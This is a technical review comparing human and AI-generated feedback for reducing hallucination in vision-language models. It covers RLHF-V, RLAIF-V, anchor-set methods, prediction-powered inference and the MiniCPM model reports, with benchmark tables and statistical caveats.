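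To show that it doesn't, Yu and colleagues compared the models' MMHal-Bench ratings across eight question categories, such as counting and attributes. LLaVA 1.5's ratings correlated at −0.09 with Muffin's and −0.08 with LLaVA 1.0's. This is weak evidence, because with only eight categories, a correlation of −0.09 is compatible with anything from about −0.75 to 0.66. Leaving out just the attribute questions would change the correlation with LLaVA 1.0 from −0.08 to 0.32. The ratings also depend partly on how informative the answers are.

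Experiments that reuse corrections on another model are more useful evidence. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues found that their data and method lowered the original LLaVA's hallucination rate by only 5.9% in relative terms, and its number of hallucinations by 13.8%. The same data and method lowered Muffin's rate on MHumanEval by 25.7%.

Old corrections can still be useful for a different, newer model. *MCM-DPO* (2025) used the *RLHF-V* data to train LLaVA-1.6 with an extended version of DPO. The hallucination rate on AMBER fell by 42.6% in relative terms, to 27.9%, although the new training method may account for much of the drop.

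AI-labeled pairs also transfer to other models. Pairs of OmniLMM's answers, labeled by OmniLMM itself, reduced hallucination in some other models more than in OmniLMM. This may be because those models had more errors to remove. LLaVA 1.5, for example, hallucinated far more than OmniLMM to begin with. OmniLMM's ratings also had a correlation of 0.81 with LLaVA 1.5's, which is consistent with the idea that pairs transfer best between models with similar weaknesses, although this figure is also based on eight categories.

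The experiment on the *RLHF-V* prompts changed the labeler, the source of the answers, the writing style and the type of feedback (corrections or choices between complete answers) all at once. The amount of data may also have differed, because the AI method can make two pairs from one prompt, while a correction makes one.

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues tested judgment directly and found GPT-4o worse than human experts at comparing answers, which is another reason not to read the result as proof that AI models judge better than people.

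Results from OPA-DPO, which fine-tunes a model on corrections before DPO, help separate the effect of who gives the feedback from the effect of its form. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4V correct LLaVA 1.5 7B's own answers. Without the fine-tuning step, training on these corrections brought the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 34.7% with 2,400 prompts and 23.0% with 4,800. The human corrections of other models' answers had brought it to 28.5%. The projects used different prompts and loss functions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that GPT-4V wrote better corrections than people did. AI-labeled pairs of the model's own answers did much better than either kind of correction. With fine-tuning first, however, GPT-4V's corrections brought the rate down to 18.7% with 2,400 prompts and 13.0% with 4,800.

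### Copying GPT-4V's descriptions

An AI model can also supply complete answers for another model to copy. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long image descriptions by GPT-4V. The model's hallucination rate rose sharply, even though GPT-4V hallucinated less often than their model did. The table shows the percentage of MHumanEval answers with each kind of error.

| Kind of error | Muffin before training | RLHF-V model | RLHF-V model trained to copy GPT-4V |
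|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 33.6 | 21.9 | 45.2 |
| Position | 16.4 | 7.5 | 10.3 |
| Number | 26.0 | 14.4 | 20.6 |
| Any error | 74.7 | 55.5 | 75.3 |

Copying GPT-4V eliminated the overall improvement, and object errors became more common than in Muffin. The model's answers now named about 1.8 times as many objects, which gave it more chances to be wrong. If its accuracy per object had stayed the same, roughly 36% of answers would have contained object errors. The actual figure was 45%, so the model probably also became less accurate about each object.

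GPT-4V could make out more detail in images than the smaller model trained on its answers. It processed images at 7.6 times the resolution, and its answers named 2.1 times as many objects. Suppose GPT-4V correctly writes that one of the two cups in a kitchen has a chipped handle. If the smaller model can't make out the chip, training it on this sentence teaches it to mention chipped handles in kitchens without visual evidence that they are there.

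Training a model to imitate another model's answers raises the probability of everything in those answers, including details that the trained model cannot see. Feedback on the trained model's own answers concerns claims it already makes, and each pair of answers includes a worse one for it to avoid. A labeler that is very good at recognizing image details is useful for feedback because it can reject false claims without training the model to describe details it cannot see.

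The distinction is not absolute because fine-tuning on corrected answers is also imitation. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5 7B on GPT-4V's minimal corrections and on reference answers, the model's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell by about half. Its descriptions also covered slightly more of the annotated objects on AMBER, 52.8% compared with 51.6%. Copying therefore seems harmful mainly when the text goes far beyond what the trained model can see. A very detailed description written by a person would probably cause the same problem, so the GPT-4V test is not evidence about how human and AI labelers compare.

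### Comparing the published recipes

One can also compare the complete recipes by how much each lowered the share of MHumanEval answers with any hallucination.

| | RLHF-V | RLAIF-V, smaller model | RLAIF-V, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Muffin, 13B | LLaVA 1.5, 7B | OmniLMM, 12B |
| Labeler | People | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | OmniLMM itself |
| Prompts | About 1,400 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
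| Rounds of new answers | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Added human data | VQAv2 | None | None |
| Loss | Weighted DPO | Plain DPO | Plain DPO |
| MHumanEval, before and after | 74.7% → 55.5% | 67.1% → 44.5% | 52.7% → 35.6% |
| Relative fall on MHumanEval | 25.7% | 33.7% | 32.4% |
| Relative fall on Object HalBench, response-level | 75.8% | 80.7% | 76.8% |

The AI-labeled recipes reduce hallucination more, but the difference on MHumanEval could easily be due to chance. If we treat each measurement as an independent sample of 146 answers, the 95% interval for the relative reduction is about 12% to 38% for *RLHF-V* and 18% to 46% for the smaller *RLAIF-V* model. On Object HalBench, the relative reductions are nearly the same.

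Human corrections lowered the hallucination rate by only 14.7%, relative to the rate after VQAv2 tuning. However, the AI-labeled recipes had the advantage of more prompts and rounds. Nobody has published results for four rounds of human corrections, which would have cost far more.

The human judgments may not be strictly comparable either. Both papers report the same MHumanEval rates for GPT-4V, Qwen-VL-Chat and the *RLHF-V* model, so Yu and colleagues apparently reused the earlier judgments for these models. If different people judged the new models, they may have applied different standards.

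OmniLMM allows a somewhat closer comparison. *RLHF-V* reports that its method produced a version of OmniLMM 12B with a mention-level hallucination rate of 4.5% on Object HalBench. The AI-labeled recipe lowered OmniLMM's rate from 10.9% to 2.9%. If both versions started from the same model, human corrections cut the rate by 59% and AI labels cut it by 73%, though the methods still differed in rounds and data.

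A model can also lower its rate by saying less, so a fair comparison needs a measure of detail. Yang and colleagues list two useful figures from AMBER's descriptive part, the share of descriptions with a hallucination and the share of annotated objects that the descriptions mention:

| Model | Descriptions with a hallucination | Annotated objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.7% | 51.6% |
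| LLaVA-1.5-7B with RLAIF-V | 16.2% | 50.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| RLHF-V, 13B | 25.1% | 46.1% |

The published *RLHF-V* model, trained on human corrections, mentioned the fewest objects and still hallucinated more often than the AI-trained model. It was built on Muffin, whose object coverage before this training is missing from the comparison. If Muffin mentioned about as many objects as LLaVA-1.5-13B, training reduced coverage by about six percentage points. However, the model's informativeness score on MMHal-Bench, which consists of specific questions, rose from 33.4 to 40.0.

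AI labels can also make a model more cautious. Lee found that *RLAIF-V* training caused a much larger loss of detail on COCO photographs than on AMBER. Alqahtani and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on several versions of an AI-made dataset and found that AMBER coverage fell from 51.7% to between 49.6% and 50.4%. On POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects, the trained models with complete results gave fewer false "yes" answers but missed slightly more objects that were present.

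In the experiment on the *RLHF-V* prompts, the mention-level hallucination rate was 62% lower with AI labels than with human corrections, and the response-level rate was 65% lower. The drop in the mention-level rate means that the model trained on AI labels did not do better just because it mentioned fewer objects. It may still have kept to the objects that were easiest to recognize, which would lower both rates. The length of the descriptions and the number of objects in them are not available for that experiment, so how much caution contributed is unknown.

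### An experiment that would vary only the labeler

No published study of hallucination in vision-language models appears to have compared human and AI labelers with everything else held constant. Such an experiment could work like this:

1. The model answers several thousand prompts, several times each.
2. People and an AI labeler separately judge the same answers, claim by claim and with the same instructions.
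3. The researchers turn both sets of verdicts into equal numbers of preference pairs, using the same rule.
4. Two copies of the model train on the two sets with identical settings, and the researchers repeat the training with several random seeds.
5. People who don't know which copy wrote an answer count its errors by type, along with the objects it describes correctly.

In two more runs, people and the AI labeler would each correct the same answers. Comparing all four runs would separate the effect of using human or AI labels from the effect of correcting an answer instead of choosing between two.

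The test set would have to be much larger than MHumanEval. If two labelers agree on 90% of the pairs, the models trained on their labels may differ by only a few points. Reliably detecting a difference between hallucination rates of 40% and 45% would take about 1,500 answers from each model, or somewhat fewer if both describe the same images. Results by error type would matter more than the overall rate, because AI labelers are weakest on counts and directions.

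Several projects have made part of this comparison. Yang and colleagues had an AI model correct the trained model's own answers, but had no human corrections of those answers to compare with the AI's. *EditCaption*, in 2026, used human corrections but had no AI-labeled counterpart. *ViGoR* compared human judgments with an object detector's feedback, but the people judged more kinds of error than the detector did. In their November 2026 experiments, Alqahtani and colleagues changed the AI judging, the repairs, the loss and the number of pairs together, and included no human labels.

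The closest comparison comes from text models. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used two existing datasets in which people had chosen the better of two answers, one of conversations with an assistant and the other of Reddit post summaries. GPT-4o labeled the same pairs, and the study then used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with those of the same model before DPO, using 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

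| Source of the labels | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| People, after automatic relabeling | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The original human labels and GPT-4o's labels performed almost equally well, with differences of 1.8 and 0.2 points that could be due to chance. The paper's main results show a wider gap because they use relabeled data as the human baseline. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the human labels, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of them for conversations and 20% for summaries. For conversations, making the labels more consistent in this way raised the win rate by 4.7 points, more than the difference between using human and GPT-4o labels.

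Using a model as the final judge could favor AI labels, although the judge and the labeler came from different companies. The near tie on summaries is also weak evidence about how human and AI labels compare on images. GPT-4o had all the text it needed to compare two summaries, whereas a labeler comparing two descriptions of a kitchen photo first has to count the cups in it correctly.

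## Experiments that combine a small human set with many AI labels

An anchor set is a small human-labeled sample used to help produce, check or correct a much larger set of AI labels. Researchers have used such samples to train an AI labeler, sometimes after first training it on artificial errors. They have also added human pairs to AI-made ones and relabeled the items an AI labeler probably got wrong. A human sample can correct an estimate of how often a model hallucinates, too.

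A few hundred or a few thousand human labels can help a great deal, but simply mixing them into a large AI-made dataset often doesn't work. In two of the experiments below, it removed nearly all of their benefit.

### Training an AI labeler on human judgments

In *ViGoR* (February 2024), Yan and colleagues used 15,440 human-judged descriptions to build a labeler that could judge many more:

1. People judged each sentence and recorded the type of any error.
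2. A copy of LLaVA trained on these judgments as a reward model. To score a sentence, it reads the image and everything in the description up to the end of that sentence.
3. LLaVA wrote five descriptions of each of 25,574 new images, and the reward model scored them.
4. An object detector checked whether the things named in each description were in the image.
5. The method added up the penalties from the reward model and the detector, and kept the description of each image with the smallest total. It also deleted any sentence that named an apparently absent object.
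6. LLaVA trained on the remaining text by ordinary fine-tuning.

The human judgments therefore helped to select among almost 128,000 descriptions, about eight times as many as people had read.

GPT-4V ranked four LLaVA versions' descriptions of 300 photographs from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The four ranks add up to 10, so the original LLaVA's ranks can be calculated from the other three versions' ranks.

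| Criterion | Original LLaVA | Detector only | Human-trained reward model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 3.29 | 2.26 | 2.48 | 1.97 |
| Counting | 3.27 | 2.27 | 2.50 | 1.96 |
| Relationships | 3.27 | 2.26 | 2.49 | 1.98 |
| Level of detail | 3.01 | 2.06 | 2.96 | 1.97 |
| Average of all seven criteria | 3.24 | 2.24 | 2.55 | 1.97 |

The combination ranked best on every criterion, so the human judgments seem to have added something the detector didn't. It is hard to tell what they added because the ranks for hallucination, counting and relationships are almost identical, even though the detector doesn't check relationships. GPT-4V probably judged each description as a whole and gave it similar ranks on every criterion.

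Scoring each sentence worked better than scoring the whole description. On MME, a test with short questions about objects, counts, positions, colors and text, LLaVA scored 960 before training. It scored 1,027 after training with a reward model that gave each description one overall score, and 1,309 with the reward model that scored sentences. The overall score was negative if a description contained any error, so it didn't identify which sentence was wrong.

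The size of that gap is doubtful, because 1,309 is also the published score of the complete system, which includes the detector. If the detector helped only the sentence-scoring version, the comparison overstates the advantage of sentence scores. The human-trained reward model also depended on the detector, since it started from a version of LLaVA already trained on the detector's feedback.

Human labels can also guide a labeler without training it, which is especially useful when the labeler is proprietary and a developer can't retrain it. The 2026 system *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* puts six human-marked answers into the prompt as worked examples. It chooses them by their similarity to the new case, with a weight of 50% for the image, 30% for the answer and 20% for the prompt. The system also fine-tunes models on human-marked spans, using three different training sets so that its judges'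 mistakes overlap less.

### Practicing on artificial errors first

In *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data*, Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx (2024) tested whether a labeler might need fewer human labels if it first learned from errors that cost almost nothing to make. They started with about 122,000 AI-written answers about photographs, in which a separate step had linked certain phrases to objects in the image. T5, a text-only language model, then replaced most of those phrases without seeing the image. For example, it might change "two cups next to the sink" to "two cups next to the toaster". The new phrase suits a kitchen but is probably false, and nobody has to mark it because its position in the answer is already known.

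Whitehead and colleagues then trained four versions of LLaVA to mark hallucinated spans, using 500, 1,000 or 10,000 human-labeled answers from Gunjal and colleagues' M-HalDetect dataset. The table gives F1 scores in percent, without and with training on artificial errors. A marked span counted as correct only if it overlapped substantially with the human-marked one.

| Detector | 500 human labels | 1,000 human labels | 10,000 human labels |
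|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 21.8 → 25.2 | 19.4 → 26.2 | 29.6 → 30.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 22.8 → 26.6 | 21.0 → 25.9 | 30.0 → 30.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 23.8 → 26.5 | 24.1 → 27.3 | 30.0 → 30.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 18.0 → 25.3 | 18.6 → 23.4 | 31.5 → 31.5 |

Every detector did better with practice and 500 human labels than with 1,000 human labels and no practice. The benefit had almost disappeared at 10,000 labels. Small differences in the table are unreliable, because going from 500 to 1,000 human labels lowered the score in four of the eight comparisons.

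Training on artificial errors helped only when it came before training on human labels. When Whitehead and colleagues mixed the artificial errors with the 10,000 human labels in a single training stage, the larger LLaVA-1.6 scored 19.1%, compared with 31.5% when it was trained on the human labels alone. If they used the whole artificial set, it outnumbered the human labels by about 12 to 1, so the detector probably learned mostly from the artificial examples. Training on the human labels last avoids this problem.

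Most of the replaced phrases were noun phrases, so training on them probably does little to help a detector find wrong positions or actions. Whitehead and colleagues measured how well the detectors marked errors but did not use them to train a model to hallucinate less. On the easier task of deciding whether a sentence contains any hallucination, their detector scored 74.6%, while GPT-4o scored 79.6% with instructions and one example. A developer today would probably do better to start from a strong general model than from a detector trained on artificial errors.

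### Adding human pairs to AI pairs

*RLAIF-V* reports the most direct test of mixed training data. Yu and colleagues trained a model on their AI-labeled pairs plus human corrections from the *RLHF-V* dataset, and it hallucinated objects in fewer Object HalBench descriptions than a model trained on the AI-labeled pairs alone. Old corrections of other models' mistakes can therefore still be a useful supplement to AI labels.

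Human-corrected text worked poorly as the preferred answer in their other experiment, but there the rejected answers were LLaVA 1.5's own, so the two answers in a pair differed in style as well as accuracy. A developer who adds human corrections to an AI-labeled set should therefore pair each one with the text it corrects.

It is less clear that the improvement came from human judgment. Yu and colleagues also added pairs from HA-DPO, which builds them automatically, and those helped too. More data, or more varied data, could explain both results. Adding the same number of extra AI-labeled pairs would be a fairer comparison.

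### Choosing which labels people check

If an AI labeler labels 90% of pairs correctly, people who relabel 1,000 random pairs will change only about 100 labels. They could correct far more by relabeling pairs the labeler probably got wrong. Hybrid preference routing, or HyPER (Miranda and colleagues, 2025), sends selected pairs to people and leaves the rest to a model. The experiments below all follow a similar plan and used only text.

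In *RLTHF* (2025), Xu and colleagues find doubtful labels with a reward model:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores both answers in each pair. The score of the answer GPT-4o preferred, minus the score of the other, shows how well the label fits the general pattern.
3. If the difference is strongly negative, the method reverses the label automatically. People label the pairs next to this group, where the difference is low but the right label is less obvious.
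4. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the AI labels that fit the pattern well. Each human label appears several times, and many doubtful AI labels are left out.
5. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

Human labels for 6% of the pairs in a dataset of conversations raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. In a dataset of summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%.

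Xu and colleagues then trained a model on each set of labels with DPO. On conversations, the model trained with human labels for the selected pairs beat the pre-DPO model 58.1% of the time, compared with 52.5% when people labeled the same number of random pairs and 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels alone. On summaries, the win rates were 62.3%, 59.8% and 59.2%, in the same order.

A further test shows how much the reward model's accuracy depends on the way human labels are added to the training data. The table gives this accuracy after five rounds. In the last two rows, people had labeled about 5% of the full dataset.

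| Version | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without repetition or filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Human labels repeated four times, doubtful AI labels removed | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without repetition and filtering, the human labels made almost no difference, presumably because the many wrong AI labels on similar pairs outweighed them. Repeating each human label eight times was worse than repeating it four times. The reward model had probably begun to memorize individual pairs. Xu and colleagues recommend labeling in about two batches, so that the second can target errors that remain after the first.

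These results may be somewhat optimistic, because a reward model had already made the human labels more consistent. New labels from several annotators would be messier and harder to learn from.

A bigger concern for hallucination is that the method looks for labels that break the pattern, so it can miss consistent mistakes. Suppose the labeler always prefers the answer with more cups. The reward model would learn this preference, the wrong labels would fit it well, and the method would keep them. Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of the labels that fit best, less than 0.1% of the data. This check could reveal a general misunderstanding of the task, but it could easily miss a mistake limited to counting.

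Comparing the labeler with other models can catch some of these confident mistakes. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, give each pair a score for how wrong the labeler is likely to be:

$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

Here $p$ is the labeler's probability that one answer is better, and $\mu$ is the average probability from several other models. If $p$ is 0.9 and $\mu$ is 0.2, $s$ is 0.65. If both are 0.5, $s$ is 0.25. People therefore see confident disagreements before uncertain cases. A mistake that all the models share still gets a low score.

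The task was to predict the preferences of different individuals. The method can prioritize people whose preferences the labeler predicts poorly. With human labels for 20% of the pairs, the method closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on the true labels for every pair. The human labels came from existing datasets of synthetic preferences, so no new annotators took part.

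Careful selection of examples clearly beat random sampling in *RLTHF*, but *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which trained classifiers to recognize hate speech on TikTok, found little advantage in it. In that study, a model had already filtered the pool for relevant material, and two of the selection methods did worse than random sampling. Random sampling may be good enough if an earlier step has already removed the easy cases.

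A developer can also choose what kind of label to ask for. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget between true labels and cheaper judgments about which of two AI labels is closer to the truth. If there are two cups and the models count three and four, a person can say that three is closer, but that judgment doesn't provide the correct count. Dong and colleagues prove that some true labels are indispensable when they contain information that the comparisons lack, because the uncertainty of the estimate grows without limit as the share of true labels approaches zero.

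Some comparisons are still worth buying if, for example, a true label costs ten times as much as a comparison but adds only five times as much information. In a test on politeness ratings of online requests, Dong and colleagues got more precise estimates by buying some comparisons than by spending the whole budget on true labels. Their method, preference-calibrated active learning, estimates a statistic rather than training a model.

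### Correcting an estimate

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's claims are false. An AI labeler can check all of them but makes mistakes, and people can check only a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two by using the human sample to measure the labeler's average error, then subtracting that error from the AI estimate:

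$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[f(X_j) - Y_j\right]$$

- $N$ is the number of claims that only the AI labeler has checked, written $\tilde{X}_i$.
- $n$ is the number of claims that people have also checked, written $X_j$.
- $f$ is 1 if the labeler flags a claim as false and 0 if it doesn't.
- $Y_j$ is 1 if people find claim $j$ false and 0 if they don't.

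Suppose the labeler flags 20% of 50,000 claims as false. People then check another 1,000 claims, chosen at random from the same source, and find that 26% are false. The labeler missed false claims amounting to 8% of this sample and wrongly flagged another 2%. It therefore underestimated the rate of false claims by 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 20% + 6% = 26%.

People found the same 26% without any help from the AI labels, but the corrected figure is more precise. Its standard error is

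$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{f-Y}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0964}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.16}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.010$$

or 1.0 percentage point. With the human labels alone it would be $\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.74 / 1{,}000}$, or 1.4 points. Getting down to 1.0 point without AI labels would take about 1,930 human checks.

The improvement comes from correcting for an unlucky sample. If the 1,000 claims happened to include more false ones than usual, people might find 27% false and the labeler might flag 21%. The difference would still be six points, and the corrected rate still 26%.

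A poor AI labeler can make the estimate less precise. Suppose it still flagged 20% of claims but missed false claims amounting to 20% of the sample and wrongly flagged another 14%. The standard error would rise to 1.8 points, higher than with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the AI labels according to their quality. For this labeler, the weight would be close to zero, so the result would be nearly the same as using only human labels.

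**The correction adjusts only the average, not the individual labels.** Among the 50,000 claims, the labeler has still missed about 4,000 false ones and wrongly flagged about 1,000. The developer knows roughly how many labels are wrong but not which ones, so preference pairs made from them contain the same errors as before.

The same principle can apply to a training loss, which is also an average. Ding and colleagues used their human labels to correct bias in the AI labels before DPO. The correction hardly changed average performance, but it helped the people whose preferences the model predicted worst. Nobody appears to have tried this for hallucination in vision-language models.

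A labeler's errors should not be measured on the examples used to train it, because a labeler usually does better on examples it has already seen. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) avoids setting aside a separate test sample. For instance, a developer could divide 1,000 human labels into five groups, train a labeler on four of them and check it on the fifth, then repeat this until each group has been used for checking. All the labels are then used for both training and checking, and the estimates are more precise than with a single split.

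### How large an anchor set should be

The standard error formula also gives the number of human checks needed for a chosen margin of error. The next table shows this number for the labeler from the first example, with 50,000 AI-labeled claims and 95% confidence.

| Margin of error | Human checks alone | Human checks combined with AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 300 | 150 |
| ±2 points | 1,850 | 960 |
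| ±1 point | 7,400 | 4,200 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many human checks. More AI labels barely help at this point, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample. A developer won't know the labeler's error rate in advance but can estimate it from the first 100 or 200 checks.

Published samples are often at the small end of this range. In *HALP* (2026), which predicts hallucinations before a model starts to answer, three experts checked 200 of GPT-4's labels and agreed with 97% of them. The 95% interval is about 94% to 99%, which is narrow enough for an overall check. But the paper also compares eight fields of application. An equal split would give each field 25 examples, and a field with no errors in its sample could still have a true error rate of about 11%.

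### Why rare errors need deliberate sampling

A random sample contains few examples of any uncommon error. If 3% of claims are about counts and a third of those are wrong, only about 10 of 1,000 random claims will be wrong counts. If the labeler misses five of them, its true miss rate could be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

Measuring the miss rate to within 10 points would take about 96 wrong counts. A developer would have to check 9,600 randomly chosen claims to find that many, but only about 290 if they selected claims that mention a number. The same approach would work for directions and text in images, which AI labelers also handle poorly.

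Claims for people to check have to be selected by what they are about, not by whether the AI labeler flagged them. People who check only flagged claims will never see the errors the labeler missed.

Sampling some kinds of claims more heavily than others distorts the overall rate of false claims unless the developer corrects for it. Suppose the sample has 300 claims about counts, 33% of them false, and 700 other claims, 25.8% of them false. The plain average is 28%. Weighting the groups by their real shares of 3% and 97% gives the correct rate of 26%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a related approach that corrects for the labeler's rates of true and false alarms. It can make this correction separately for parts of the data where the labeler is more or less reliable.

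### Keeping the human labels independent and current

People who see the AI labeler's verdict first may accept it, which would inflate the labeler's measured accuracy on the anchor set. The safest approach is to hide the verdict. If annotators need AI assistance to work fast enough, a developer can use the method in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which mixes in tasks where the assistant's label is deliberately wrong. The developer can then identify annotators who aren't checking carefully because they accept many of the wrong labels.

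An anchor set can also go out of date. If the developer switches to a new AI labeler, they can run it on the same claims and compare its labels with the existing human ones, so no new human labels are needed. If they retrain the vision-language model, the old claims may no longer resemble what the model writes. People then need to check some new answers, because the correction formula assumes that the human-checked and AI-labeled claims come from the same distribution.

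This matters especially for methods like *RLAIF-V*, in which the model writes new answers in each of four rounds. A developer with the capacity for 1,000 checks could do 250 in each round. The standard error for each round would be about 2 points instead of 1, but the developer would notice if the labeler became less reliable as the model's remaining errors became harder to see. The developer should also avoid using some of the checked claims to train the labeler or revise its prompt, so that they can serve as an independent test.

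## What developers of released models report using

Developers of released models have to choose a source of feedback without a controlled comparison, since researchers have not yet published one. In their technical reports, they state what they chose but seldom explain why, and most of the hallucination figures reflect all of the training, not just the feedback. One of the clearest records comes from the MiniCPM series by OpenBMB, an open-source community that works with the Chinese company ModelBest. The team trained an early model on human corrections, switched to AI feedback in 2024 and was still using it in April 2026.

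The team includes researchers who invented both RLHF-V and RLAIF-V, so its switch from one to the other is good evidence of which it found more practical, but not an independent endorsement.

### One team's change of method

The team's OmniLMM-12B learned from human corrections through RLHF-V. The developers' description, reposted as Proginn's *OmniLMM-12B*, calls it the first state-of-the-art open model aligned with this kind of human feedback and ranks it first among open models on MMHal-Bench. Later releases relied on AI feedback:

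| Release | Date | Reported feedback against hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| OmniLMM-12B | Early 2024 | Human corrections (RLHF-V) |
| MiniCPM-V 2.0 | April 2024 | AI feedback, labeled by OmniLMM 12B |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 | May 2024 | AI feedback, labeled by LLaVA-NeXT-Yi 34B |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | September 2025 | AI feedback on images and video |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | April 2026 | AI feedback on images |
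| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | May 2026 | Not stated in the model card |

*MiniCPM-V* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the details for the 2024 models. The team made only 6,000 preference pairs from 3,000 images, with ten answers to each prompt. If the released version of OmniLMM labeled the data for MiniCPM-V 2.0, the human corrections that trained OmniLMM also indirectly influenced the AI labels.

Even this fairly open report doesn't make it fully clear whether the feedback came from humans, AI or both. The training section describes only RLAIF-V, but the introduction also credits RLHF-V, and a table of the models' components lists RLHF-V under alignment. Human corrections may therefore have been used for one or both models.

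The team also applied AI feedback to the model it had trained on human corrections. According to a Hugging Face page, RLAIF-V-12B is a relative of OmniLMM-12B trained on the AI-labeled dataset. MiniCPM-V 2.6's developers report on Hugging Face that RLAIF-V gave the model lower hallucination rates than GPT-4o and GPT-4V on Object HalBench.

### A small gain on a stronger model

Yao and colleagues published a comparison of the same model with and without the feedback stage, which is rare in reports on released models. They give the Object HalBench results as scores, which are converted to hallucination rates in the table.

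| Measure for MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 | Without RLAIF-V | With RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response-level | 13.1% | 10.3% |
| Object HalBench, mention-level | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| OpenCompass, average of general tests | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| LLaVA Bench, conversation and description | 85.4 | 86.7 |
| MMMU, academic questions about images | 46.2 | 45.8 |

The response-level improvement is about eight of 300 photograph descriptions, which could be due to chance. The rate fell by 21% in relative terms, compared with 81% when Yu and colleagues applied RLAIF-V to the much weaker LLaVA 1.5. The two projects used different numbers of pairs and rounds, but one would expect a smaller gain from a model that already invents few objects. The general scores barely changed, so the feedback did no obvious harm.

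Even without RLAIF-V, the model had a response-level hallucination rate of 13.1%, slightly below GPT-4V's 13.6%. In the report's introduction, however, Yao and colleagues credit both RLAIF-V and RLHF-V with making the model hallucinate less than GPT-4V.

Comparing successive releases is much less informative. MiniCPM-V 1.0, which had no RLAIF-V stage, hallucinated objects in 21.6% of its descriptions, and version 2.0 did so in 14.5%. But version 2.0 also accepted images with up to nine times as many pixels and had an extra pre-training stage. Either change could have helped it recognize objects, so the 7.1-point drop can't be credited to AI feedback.

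### More AI feedback in 2025

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, extended the same claim-by-claim checking to video, where they found hallucination especially pronounced, and trained on image and video preference pairs with DPO. They also used the method beyond preference training, to filter fine-tuning text. A model checked the claims in each long worked solution before it could enter the fine-tuning data.

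Training also grew in scale. The supplement to *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2026) lists 400 training steps with 256 examples each for the RLAIF-V stage. If each example was one pair, the model trained on 102,400 pairs, counting any repeats. The dataset for the 2024 models had 6,000 pairs.

The next table compares the finished model with other open models of the time. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

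| Model | Object HalBench, response-level | Object HalBench, mention-level | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.5, 8B | 9.3 | 5.2 | 19.4 |
| InternVL3, 8B | 11.3 | 6.5 | 24.3 |
| GLM-4.1V, 9B | 12.3 | 6.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 13.7 | 7.7 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 17.0 | 8.9 | 38.2 |

Yu and colleagues attribute MiniCPM-V 4.5's lead to RLAIF-V, but the table isn't enough to show this because the models differ in architecture and in all their training data. MiniCPM-V 4.5 also reasoned step by step before answering, and its results were averaged over three runs, whereas the InternVL3 and Qwen models answered directly. The paper's ablations test four other design choices, including the mix of long and short reasoning and the way the model compresses video, but none removes the RLAIF-V stage.

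Some of the gaps are also small. MiniCPM-V 4.5 leads InternVL3 by six descriptions on Object HalBench and GLM-4.1V by about three answers on MMHal-Bench. It did little better on Object HalBench than MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 had more than a year earlier. The response-level hallucination rate fell from 10.3% to 9.3%, while the mention-level rate rose from 5.0% to 5.2%. The test may no longer be sensitive enough to show what the additional feedback achieved.

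The account of the RLAIF-V stage for MiniCPM-V 4.5 also doesn't name the model that checked the claims, though the report on the 2024 models names the two used for them. So an outside researcher can't test whether the unnamed model was poor at counting or at judging direction.

### The human part of the training

Other stages of training still relied on human judgment. Before the AI feedback began, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the 2024 models on data from both people and strong models such as GPT-4. The data included VQAv2, which had also helped in RLHF-V, so people had already influenced how accurately the models described images.

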